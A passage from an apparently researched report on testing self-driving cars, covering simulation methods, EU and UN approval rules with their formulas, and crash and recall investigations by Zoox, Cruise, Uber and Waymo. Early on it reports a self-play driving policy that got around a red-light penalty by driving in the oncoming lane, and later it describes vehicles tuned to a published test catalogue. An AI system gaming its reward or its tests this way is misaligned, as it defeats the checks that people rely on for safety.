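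The benchmark results don't settle this, because the other vehicles in *NuPlan* and Waymax followed versions of the IDM. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later tried to reproduce the method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, training policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored about 30 on a CARLA benchmark on which Gigaflow scored 93. The models were ten times smaller than Gigaflow's and had at most 630 years of experience, so the gap doesn't show that Gigaflow is flawed, but some of their faults suggest what can go wrong. One policy learned to avoid the penalty for crossing a red light's stop line by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. When it tried to overtake and met a CARLA vehicle coming the other way, both braked, and neither did anything to resolve the stand-off.

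Adding human data to self-play makes the resulting driving more human-like. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play scored 0.68 on the Waymo realism measure without human data and 0.725 with a little. A model trained to imitate people scored 0.755 but collided more often. These scores aren't comparable with the 2023 results because Waymo has revised the scoring.

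### Making rare encounters frequent

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so engineers make dangerous behaviour more common and then correct for it. If real drivers cut in closely once in 10,000 encounters and simulated drivers do it once in ten, each simulated close cut-in counts for a thousandth of a real one. A hundred such cut-ins in 1,000 runs, five of them ending in crashes, would then imply a real crash rate of five per million encounters. Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) used this kind of weighting with simulated vehicles trained to make rare adversarial moves. The correction works only if engineers know the real frequency. If close cut-ins are five times as common as they think, the crash rate is five times as high as they estimate. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered simulated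 traffic towards three kinds of crash, raising the collision rates from 1.7% to 20%, from 2.9% to 15% and from 4.5% to 7.9%. Despite the title, they made the crash data themselves, partly by combining recorded vehicles from different moments and partly by running a prediction model until vehicles collided. Their rates measure how efficiently the method finds crashes and have no known relation to how often those crashes happen on a road.

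### The tester's model of people

All these methods test the automated car against a model of how people drive. If the car's forecasts come from the same model, or from one trained on the same recordings, the test can miss the model's mistakes. Suppose the forecasts and the simulation both have oncoming drivers slow down when a car turns across them. The planner pulls out because it predicts that the oncoming car will slow, the simulated driver slows, and the car passes the test. In the earlier example of a car edging forward, the planner assumed that 99.9% of drivers would yield when the true figure was 90%. If the simulated drivers also yield 99.9% of the time, a million runs will give a crash rate very close to one in 1,000 turns instead of the one in ten expected on the road, and more runs will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

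It helps to use different models for the forecasts and the simulated traffic, and to test against several kinds of traffic. But models trained on similar recordings can share a mistake, because the same responses are missing from every recording. *ReactDrive* (2026), a model that generates video of traffic, addresses the missing evidence with blind comparisons, in which people compare its road users' reactions with those from another model. This can expose reactions that look absurd, but viewers can't tell whether 90% or 99.9% of drivers would have braked.

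Evidence to break the circle has to come from real encounters, such as the randomly varied ones described earlier. Regulators who accept simulation for approval also ask makers to show that it is credible. Without measured reactions, simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. An engineer can examine a simulated crash and decide whether a person might have driven as the simulated road user did, but a run without a crash gives the engineer nothing comparable to examine.

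## Scenario tests for regulatory approval

Approval rules are meant to settle in advance, for all manufacturers, which simulated crashes a good driver would have avoided. They list the situations a vehicle must handle, give ranges for speeds and distances, and separate the crashes it must avoid from those that no careful driver could have prevented.

### From a situation to a pass mark

In a cut-in, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space in front of the automated car. Testers set a range for each relevant quantity, such as a closing speed of 10 to 60 km/h, a time to collision (TTC) of 0.5 to 4 seconds at the cut-in, and a sideways speed of 0.5 to 2 metres per second. One value from each range makes a test that a team can run on a track. Ten values for each of the three quantities give 1,000 tests, all on the same dry, straight road.

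The standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a scenario-based method for motorways. Its catalogue includes cut-ins, braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle. It also covers conditions that impair the sensors or make the vehicle harder to control. The vehicle has to avoid a crash if the other road user's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable and a competent, careful driver could have prevented the crash.

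Testers can use recorded traffic to set the limits of what is foreseeable, as with the bounds described earlier, but a fleet soon meets behaviour beyond them. Suppose makers test the range that contains 99.9% of recorded cut-ins, and each car meets one cut-in per hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would then meet ten cut-ins outside the tested range every day.

### A careful driver as the yardstick

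UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that drive a car on a motorway until they ask the person in the driving seat to take over. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment extended it to 130 km/h and to lane changes. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation includes a model of a careful driver that helps define "preventable".

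The model driver reacts to a cut-in on a fixed timetable:

- The driver notices the other car once it has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
- Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
- The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

To avoid a crash at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the model driver needs to notice the other car about 2.55 seconds before they would collide. The same arithmetic applies to a cut-out, in which the car ahead swerves and reveals a stationary car. At 60 km/h, the model driver stops in time if the stationary car is four seconds away. If it is two seconds away, the driver hits it, and the regulation would class the crash as unpreventable.

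A real driver's reaction time depends on how obvious the danger is. Someone may take a while to realise that a gentle drift is a lane change, but reacts quickly to a sudden swerve. In 2022, Waymo researchers published a reference model that allows for this, called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model driver expects the other road user to behave in a certain way and begins to respond once enough evidence has built up against that expectation.

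Waymo used the model as a benchmark in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond with either the model driver or its own system. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The model driver is a harder benchmark than an average driver, who sometimes looks away. But Waymo designed both the benchmark and the system it tested, the set of crashes was small, and the other vehicle followed its reconstructed path whatever the responding driver did.

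### The European cut-in rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to take over. Annex III describes how authorities assess them, and includes a formula for cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other road user has come more than 30 centimetres into its lane, is at least

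$$\text{TTC}_{\text{cut-in}} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the vehicle's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the time it needs to start braking, and $\tau$ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For an ordinary vehicle, the regulation sets $\beta$ at 6 m/s², $\rho$ at 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the braking term is 1.39 seconds and the other two terms add 0.25 seconds. The total is 1.64 seconds, which puts the other car about 27 metres ahead.

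Buses with standing or unbelted passengers have a more lenient limit, because hard braking would throw people over. For these buses, the formula uses a braking deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in.

| Closing speed | EU limit, ordinary vehicle | EU limit, standing or unbelted passengers | What Regulation 157's model driver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s | 1.1 s |
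| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s | 1.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s | 1.8 s |

The last column assumes that the car cutting in is 1.9 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The model driver notices it about 0.72 seconds before it is 30 centimetres into the next lane. On these assumptions, an ordinary automated vehicle has to avoid some cut-ins that the model driver could not, mainly because the vehicle starts braking much sooner.

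The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. A motorcyclist who emerges from behind a lorry half a second before entering the lane is therefore not covered. The vehicle must still respond when a cut-in falls below the limits. It may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing its severity, but only if the maker can show that this is safer for everyone involved.

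The regulation requires vehicles to meet these limits in all environmental conditions. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, a vehicle closing at 60 km/h needs about 3 seconds instead of 1.64. Driving more slowly narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The manufacturer must also rely on steering, exclude such roads from the ODD, or, as the regulation allows, document different parameters and justify them with in-service data.

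A vehicle's own speed also affects which cut-ins it has to avoid, and driving faster can remove the requirement. If it passes a slow queue at a closing speed of 60 km/h and a car pulls out 17 metres ahead, the time to collision is one second, so the rule doesn't require avoidance. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the time to collision would be two seconds, well above the limit of 0.94 seconds at that speed, and the vehicle would have to avoid the car. A separate clause requires the vehicle to anticipate possible cut-ins, but it sets no numerical limit, so an assessor has to judge whether 60 km/h past that queue was too fast.

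### Turning across traffic

For turns, the regulation makes assumptions about the other driver instead of the automated vehicle. Oncoming traffic with right of way should not normally have to slow down. If dense traffic justifies it, the European Commission allows a smaller gap, but the oncoming car's time to the crossing point must never fall below

$$\text{TTC}_{\text{int}} = \frac{v_c}{2\beta} + \rho$$

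where $v_c$ is the oncoming car's speed, $\beta$ is 3 m/s² and $\rho$ is 1.5 seconds. The formula gives the time that corresponds to the oncoming car's stopping distance if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s².

The oncoming car in the left-turn example is travelling at 59 km/h and is 5.5 seconds away. At that speed, the limit is about 4.2 seconds, or 69 metres. The limit rises with speed, so a maker that always used five seconds as its limit would comply at 59 km/h but break the rule above about 76 km/h.

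The word "never" is ambiguous. If the limit applies until the turning car has left the crossing point, and the car takes 4.5 seconds to get clear, the oncoming car must be at least 8.7 seconds away when the turn starts. Of the drivers Ragland and colleagues filmed, 85% accepted a gap of about that length. If the limit applies only when the turn starts, 4.2 seconds is enough, and only about 15% of those drivers accepted a gap that short.

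The more permissive reading seems more likely, because the strict one would make an exception for dense traffic harder to meet than the general rule. But the permissive reading relies on the oncoming driver slowing down. A driver who holds 59 km/h from the minimum distance arrives about 0.3 seconds before the turning car is clear, and one who accelerates at 2 m/s² arrives a full second before.

Merging has its own formula, in which $v_e$ is the speed of the automated car and $v_a$ that of the car approaching from behind:

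$$\text{TTC}_{\text{dyn}} = \frac{v_e + v_a}{2\beta} + \rho$$

If the automated car turns into a road at 20 km/h and the approaching car travels at 50 km/h, the limit is 4.7 seconds, or a gap of about 40 metres. A driver who reacts and brakes as the rule assumes needs only 24 metres if the automated car keeps moving at 20 km/h. The formula is more cautious because it leaves out the distance the automated car covers while the other driver brakes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, replaced the diagram that goes with these rules but did not change the formulas.

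### Pedestrians and cyclists

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If an obstacle such as a parked van hides the person, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

The rule for visible pedestrians gives no minimum warning time. Someone who steps off the kerb one metre from the vehicle's path reaches it in about 0.7 seconds. With the braking figures from the cut-in rule, a vehicle could stop in that time only if it were travelling at about 20 km/h or less. Read strictly, the rule would therefore require the vehicle to slow to about 20 km/h whenever it passes close to a waiting pedestrian. The car in IEEE's example, which allows for people jumping sideways into the road, behaves in much the same way. A neighbouring clause refers to the cut-in formula for pedestrians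 who might start to cross, which would be far less demanding.

The speed limits in the rule are low, since 5 km/h is a brisk walk and children who run into roads move faster. The regulation separately requires the vehicle to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical situations in its operational design domain (ODD), and makers have to generate further scenarios to cover them. A crash with a running child is plainly foreseeable, so a maker's responsibility doesn't end at 5 km/h.

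### What the maker has to foresee

The Commission's research centre tried to explain "reasonably foreseeable" in its guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which describes a continuum of likelihood. Another driver's braking may be what anyone would expect, unreasonable but fairly likely, or extremely unlikely, for example when a driver suddenly cuts in and brakes fully on a clear, fast road.

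The numerical rules also fail to cover a car that cuts in and then brakes hard. The automated vehicle must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but only if no other vehicle has just cut in. The cut-in formula uses the closing speed at the moment of the cut-in and makes no allowance for braking afterwards. Honest drivers rarely cut in and then brake hard, but someone staging a crash for insurance money would.

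For approval, a vehicle must pass the listed scenarios, and its maker must also show that it doesn't increase risk compared with human-driven vehicles, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that prevented many rear-end crashes but handled left turns worse than people do wouldn't meet this requirement. The maker chooses the measure of overall risk, and the regulation suggests one fatality per ten million hours of operation as a possible target. The reasoning of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which they applied to a target a hundred times stricter, implies that demonstrating the suggested rate would take about 300 million miles of driving.

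Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not yet be detailed enough for such comparisons, and accept expert judgement instead. They also warn that crash statistics include drunk and careless drivers, so a vehicle that only matches the average hasn't matched a competent and careful driver. They suggest that makers could set a more ambitious target, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much more ambitious it should be.

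### The global rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two regulations with harmonised technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. *ADS* (2026), UNECE's page of session reports, records that twelve parties voted for GTR 26 on 24 June, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

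The draft global rules set few fixed pass marks. Instead, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning documented processes for finding and correcting hazards, which assessors audit. It must also validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, combine the results in a safety case, and monitor the vehicles once they are in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft's requirements for driving behaviour as general and qualitative. The global approach largely leaves figures such as the 1.64 seconds in the European cut-in rule to the manufacturer's safety case.

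The definition of "other road user" is still under discussion. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Other experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and UNECE records that they agreed to return to the matter after the vote. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so the dispute was mostly about which general duties would extend to animals.

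The forum's working party on automated vehicles has written guidance to go with the two regulations. A May 2026 draft, UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. The working party submitted a later version to the forum's session of 16–20 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the evidence manufacturers should supply and is meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules in the same way.

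The United States voted for GTR 26, and its representative had said in January that the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. Meanwhile, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, is updating its own guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on possible chapters, such as safety cases, testing methods and driving competencies. The guidance will be voluntary, so it won't make any scenario test compulsory.

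China's representative told the working party in January that the corresponding national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer selling in both China and the United States may therefore have to meet specific requirements in China and present a safety-case argument in the United States for the same manoeuvre.

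### Test vehicles that follow a script

In a track test, the other car is usually a dummy on a moving platform or a vehicle whose driver follows instructions. Its timing and movements are scripted, which makes the test repeatable. This suits an emergency such as a late cut-in, where the other driver's choices hardly matter any more. An assessor learns much less from a scripted test of a left turn, in which both drivers adjust to each other for several seconds.

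One of the tests that the European Commission added in March 2026 for automated valet parking shows the limitation of a fixed script. The automated car is about to leave a parking space when another vehicle, which has right of way, drives past, and the automated car has to let it go. A human driver might have stopped to let the automated car out, or hesitated and left it unclear who should go first. An automated car that waited for as long as any other vehicle was in sight would also handle the scripted vehicle correctly. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so it could penalise needless waiting, but the scripted events do not provoke any.

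The general European rules require a vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, but they set no limit on how long it may wait at a junction. A numerical limit would be hard to choose, since a two-minute wait could be too cautious on a quiet road but correct on a busy one.

Regulators address this problem mainly by testing the vehicle among real road users. European approval authorities must check its overall behaviour in traffic as well as on a track. Real drivers negotiate with the vehicle, but a test drive contains few encounters of any one type. If a vehicle completes 30 unprotected left turns without a fault, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about one in ten.

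### Tuning a vehicle to the catalogue

Makers can also optimise their vehicles for a published list of tests, as has happened in crash testing. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute tried the same impact on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one performed as well.

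Training an automated vehicle to handle every cut-in within the tested ranges is useful. But the vehicle may still respond badly to behaviour the test catalogue leaves out, such as a car that drifts halfway into the lane, returns and then cuts in. The European cut-in formula treats the other car's entry into the lane as a single moment, so a system trained mainly on clean lane changes could do well on the cut-in test and still handle this manoeuvre badly.

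Assessors can reduce the problem by varying the tests. The European Commission lets authorities check any performance requirement with their own tests and use scenarios that aren't on the list. It also tells makers not to limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values observed in databases. But a small number of surprise tests will probably miss a rare fault. If a vehicle fails in 1% of the situations within a range, 20 randomly chosen tests have only an 18% chance of finding a failure.

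Simulation makes it easy to run hundreds of tests, and the European rules allow it for situations that are difficult to stage. The manufacturer has to show that the simulator's results agree with physical tests, and simulation can't replace the track tests listed in the regulation. Comparing the simulator with track tests can confirm that simulated brakes and sensors behave like real ones, but if the cars on the track also followed a script, it can't confirm that simulated drivers behave like real drivers.

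In September 2026 the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging scenario information. If it succeeds, a rare situation that one company finds, such as a strange manoeuvre, would be added to the other companies' tests before their vehicles encounter it.

### Who judges the argument

Qualitative duties avoid some of these problems because they set no number that a maker could tune a vehicle to, but they leave much to the assessor's judgement. Suppose one maker argues that its vehicle may turn with a gap of 4.5 seconds because most oncoming drivers slow down, and another insists on seven seconds. Both could present a coherent safety case. If an authority accepts the first argument, its approval may also apply in other countries, because members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. This gives a maker with a weak argument a reason to look for a lenient authority.

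Industry prefers this approach to fixed limits. After the vote, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA said that a safety case built on established standards ensures high levels of safety while leaving room for innovation. Their preference is reasonable, because the gap needed to cross a junction safely depends on the vehicle. A vehicle that clears the junction in three seconds can safely use a gap that would be unsafe for one that needs five, so a single limit would be wrong for at least one of them. The European turning formula has this weakness because it uses the oncoming car's speed but not the time the turn takes.

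Regulators have responded to the worry about uneven judgement with the guidance document and a workshop where authorities can compare interpretations, which first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's list of remaining work for the next phase includes how to test whether a safety case is suitable and how makers should generate the evidence for it. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end models because it is concerned that assessors can't see why such a model acted as it did, may not be able to reproduce the behaviour, and will struggle to find the cause after a crash. A safety case that explains each step of the left turn is much harder to write for an end-to-end model, which has no separate steps.

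Monitoring after approval is meant to catch problems the assessors missed. Under the European rules, a manufacturer must report safety-critical crashes without delay, report within a month any occurrence that needs a remedy, and report overall performance every year. If a manufacturer used its own parameters instead of the regulation's, its monitoring data must support them.

Near misses could give an earlier warning than crashes if the measure used to find them is good. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of such measures, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American project that recorded people's everyday driving. Time to collision separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored slightly higher, at 0.883. Crashes are so rare compared with normal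 driving that even a measure with these scores would flag many harmless encounters for every dangerous one, and engineers would have to sort through them.

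## Crash and recall reports in which the vehicle misread another road user

When an automated vehicle crashes, its logs usually contain the forecasts it was acting on. Investigators can compare those forecasts with what the other road user did, and work out whether the vehicle misjudged that road user's decision or movement, or a rule of the road.

Most public reports of this kind are American. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS. A company that finds a safety defect in its software must also file a recall report, although by then it has usually installed the corrected software in its own cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates a few crashes in depth. It can recommend changes but can't order them.

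### Expecting the wrong decision

On 14 February 2016, a car that Google was testing in Silicon Valley pulled out to get around some sandbags, and its left front corner struck the right side of a city bus. The car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and nobody was injured. CBS News reported, based on Google's filing with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, that the software had predicted the bus would yield.

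At those speeds the bus covered more than seven metres for every metre the car moved, so the bus driver had little time to notice the car pulling out and respond. Google accepted some of the blame, because there would have been no crash if its car had stayed where it was. It then adjusted its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. The change suggests that the forecasts had not distinguished enough between bus drivers and car drivers. Averaging forecast error over all vehicles can hide this fault.

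On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). It occurs when a car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software predicts with too much confidence that the car will continue into the lane and plans the robotaxi's path on that basis, so the robotaxi can't respond in time when the car stops.

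The robotaxi was empty and the crash caused no injuries. Zoox suspended all driverless operation afterwards, and within two days its engineers used simulation to establish that the problem arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h). Speed may matter because a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 25 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 39 metres from 45 mph, so a late correction is much more likely to fail at the higher speed. Zoox resumed service on slower roads, found the root cause the next day, and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

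The affected software had been on public roads since August 2024. Simulation could probably have exposed the fault before the crash if it had included a car that creeps out and stops. The minimum average displacement error would have helped less, because it does not account for the probability the model assigned to each path.

### A left turn that stopped halfway

The crash most relevant to the left-turn example happened in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected left turn. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted this car would turn right, into the street the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car then left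 the lane, continued straight, and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise said that the other car's lane reasonably indicated a right turn. But the car's speed was evidence against a turn. On a turn with a radius of ten metres, an ordinary car loses its grip at around 20 mph. A driver doing 40 mph would have to slow to about half that speed before turning, which takes at least 15 metres of very hard braking. The filing doesn't include the car's distance from the corner or whether it was slowing, so it's unclear how strong this evidence was.

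The crash also shows the danger of assuming that others obey the rules. Driving straight from a right-turn lane is illegal, so a planner that excluded illegal behaviour from its reachable sets would have treated the place where the Cruise car stopped as safe from the oncoming car.

Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced its operating area. It updated the software in all 80 cars on 6 July, then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise said this was the only such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 26,000. The count of turns is weak evidence of how well the software handled speeding drivers in the wrong lane, because Cruise didn't report how many of them its cars had met. The police considered the other driver most at fault, and the Cruise car would probably not have been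 to blame under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety either.

### Getting the movement wrong

In some crashes the software misjudged how an object could move, before the other party's intentions mattered. The earliest case is also the best documented, because both vehicles were automated and both teams shared their logs. It happened on 3 November 2007 in the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the US military research agency DARPA held on a closed course in California. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the crash from both sides.

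Cornell's vehicle, Skynet, reached an intersection first. Small errors in its detection of some concrete barriers made its path seem blocked, so it stopped and started several times and once reversed. MIT's vehicle, Talos, came up behind and began to pass on the left. Talos's software classified objects as moving only above 3 metres per second and treated everything else as static. Skynet set off again at 1.5 metres per second, so Talos treated it as a cluster of static objects, did not forecast its movement, and turned right across its front to line up with the lane. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before impact, and Talos was still moving at 1.5 metres per second when they touched.

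Skynet's software failed to detect Talos in time because it ignored vehicles outside its lane boundaries, which it had drawn too narrowly for the turn. It began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the collision. Both vehicles were only scraped and finished the race.

Fletcher and colleagues found that Talos would have yielded if Skynet had been moving at more than 3 metres per second, so Skynet's low speed contributed to the crash. As Talos moved, its view of walls and parked cars changed in ways that looked like motion, and a lower threshold would have led it to classify many of these stationary objects as moving vehicles. About 90 minutes before the Skynet crash, Talos had collided with another slow-moving robot that it took for a stationary object. Less than an hour after the Skynet crash, it turned across the front of a third robot that it also saw as static, but the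 two did not collide.

A human driver would have been wary of Skynet even when it was stopped. Earlier in the race, a DARPA escort driver had mounted the kerb rather than pass close in front of it, although there was room on the road.

MIT had tried classifying vehicles explicitly but abandoned the approach a few months before the race. In one test, the software briefly lost track of a car at an intersection, gave it a new identity when it reappeared, and treated it as a late arrival, so MIT's car, Talos, went out of turn. A changing classification had a much worse result in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road.

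The car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it had no basis for predicting that they would cross the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

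The car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h), so it was then some 23 metres from her. Full braking at 7 m/s² takes about 26 metres from that speed, so even if the car had braked instantly, it would have hit her at around 15 mph. Four seconds before impact the car was 77 metres away, and gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it well short of her. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The claim is plausible, but the engineers already knew which case the new software had to handle.

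Uber also relied on a human safety driver, who was watching a video. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, Bus & Motorcoach News reported. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and weak safety culture as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

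In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. The software had detected that the bus could bend, and it predicted the rear section's movement from that of the front. When the rear section blocked the sensors' view of the front, the software kept using its estimate of the front section's path, and the car braked too late when the back of the bus slowed. Cruise updated the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

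In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck were facing different directions. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might have interpreted the scene differently. Waymo updated its fleet and in February 2024 recalled 444 vehicles.

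### Braking for a danger that wasn't there

An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash too. In April 2024, two Zoox test cars with safety drivers on board braked harder than they needed to, and in each case a motorcycle hit the car from behind. In Las Vegas, the software braked for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind a Zoox car and moved across the lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

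NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Zoox updated the software in its test cars in July and in its driverless robotaxis in November. It argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. Zoox decided to file a recall in March 2025, after it had already replaced the software, and cited NHTSA's position as one of the reasons.

A simulator whose traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model would have hidden this fault, because its vehicles hardly ever run into the back of a car that stops without reason. The rules for safe following distance also make whoever is behind responsible for keeping a safe gap, so a maker could prove its car blameless in both crashes. Neither method measures the harm a false alarm does to a motorcyclist.

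### Stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

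Waymo's software has features that stop the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said these features had not caused this kind of problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix gave staying put priority over clearing the way.

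Waymo's change to one part of the software had caused a fault in the behaviour of another part. The average error on recorded traffic would be unlikely to reveal this, because stopped school buses make up a tiny share of any dataset and the new method may well have been more accurate overall. A simulated or staged school-bus stop could have caught the fault, but the cars had slowed or stopped first, so a test that ended once the car was stationary would have recorded a pass.

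Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles between 22 September and 17 November.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but local counts are higher. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail from NHTSA to Waymo, cited a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 incidents. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that by 1 December the district had counted a twentieth, two weeks after the fix. The district said that Waymo refused its request to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. In Atlanta, the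 school system had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of those six happened before late August, the software release can't have been the only cause.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an event in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a cause outside the software. A driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still extended.

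Five human drivers passed the bus as well. Recordings of that street would have given a driving model five examples of people ignoring the rule, so imitation is a poor way to learn it. Engineers also have to test the remote assistant as a safeguard, and simulating the software alone leaves that person out. A separate rule that kept the car stopped whenever its own cameras detected a bus with flashing lights would have made the question to the assistant unnecessary, but a false detection could then leave the car stuck.

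On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported school bus violations came after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is weaker evidence against the fix than it may seem, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year had passed since the update. Even if the weekly rate had fallen considerably, there would be more incidents after the fix than before it. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes, as the January one did.

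Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Schools are closed for part of that period, and a car that passes a bus gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records it. To settle the question, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the fix.

### A child between queued cars

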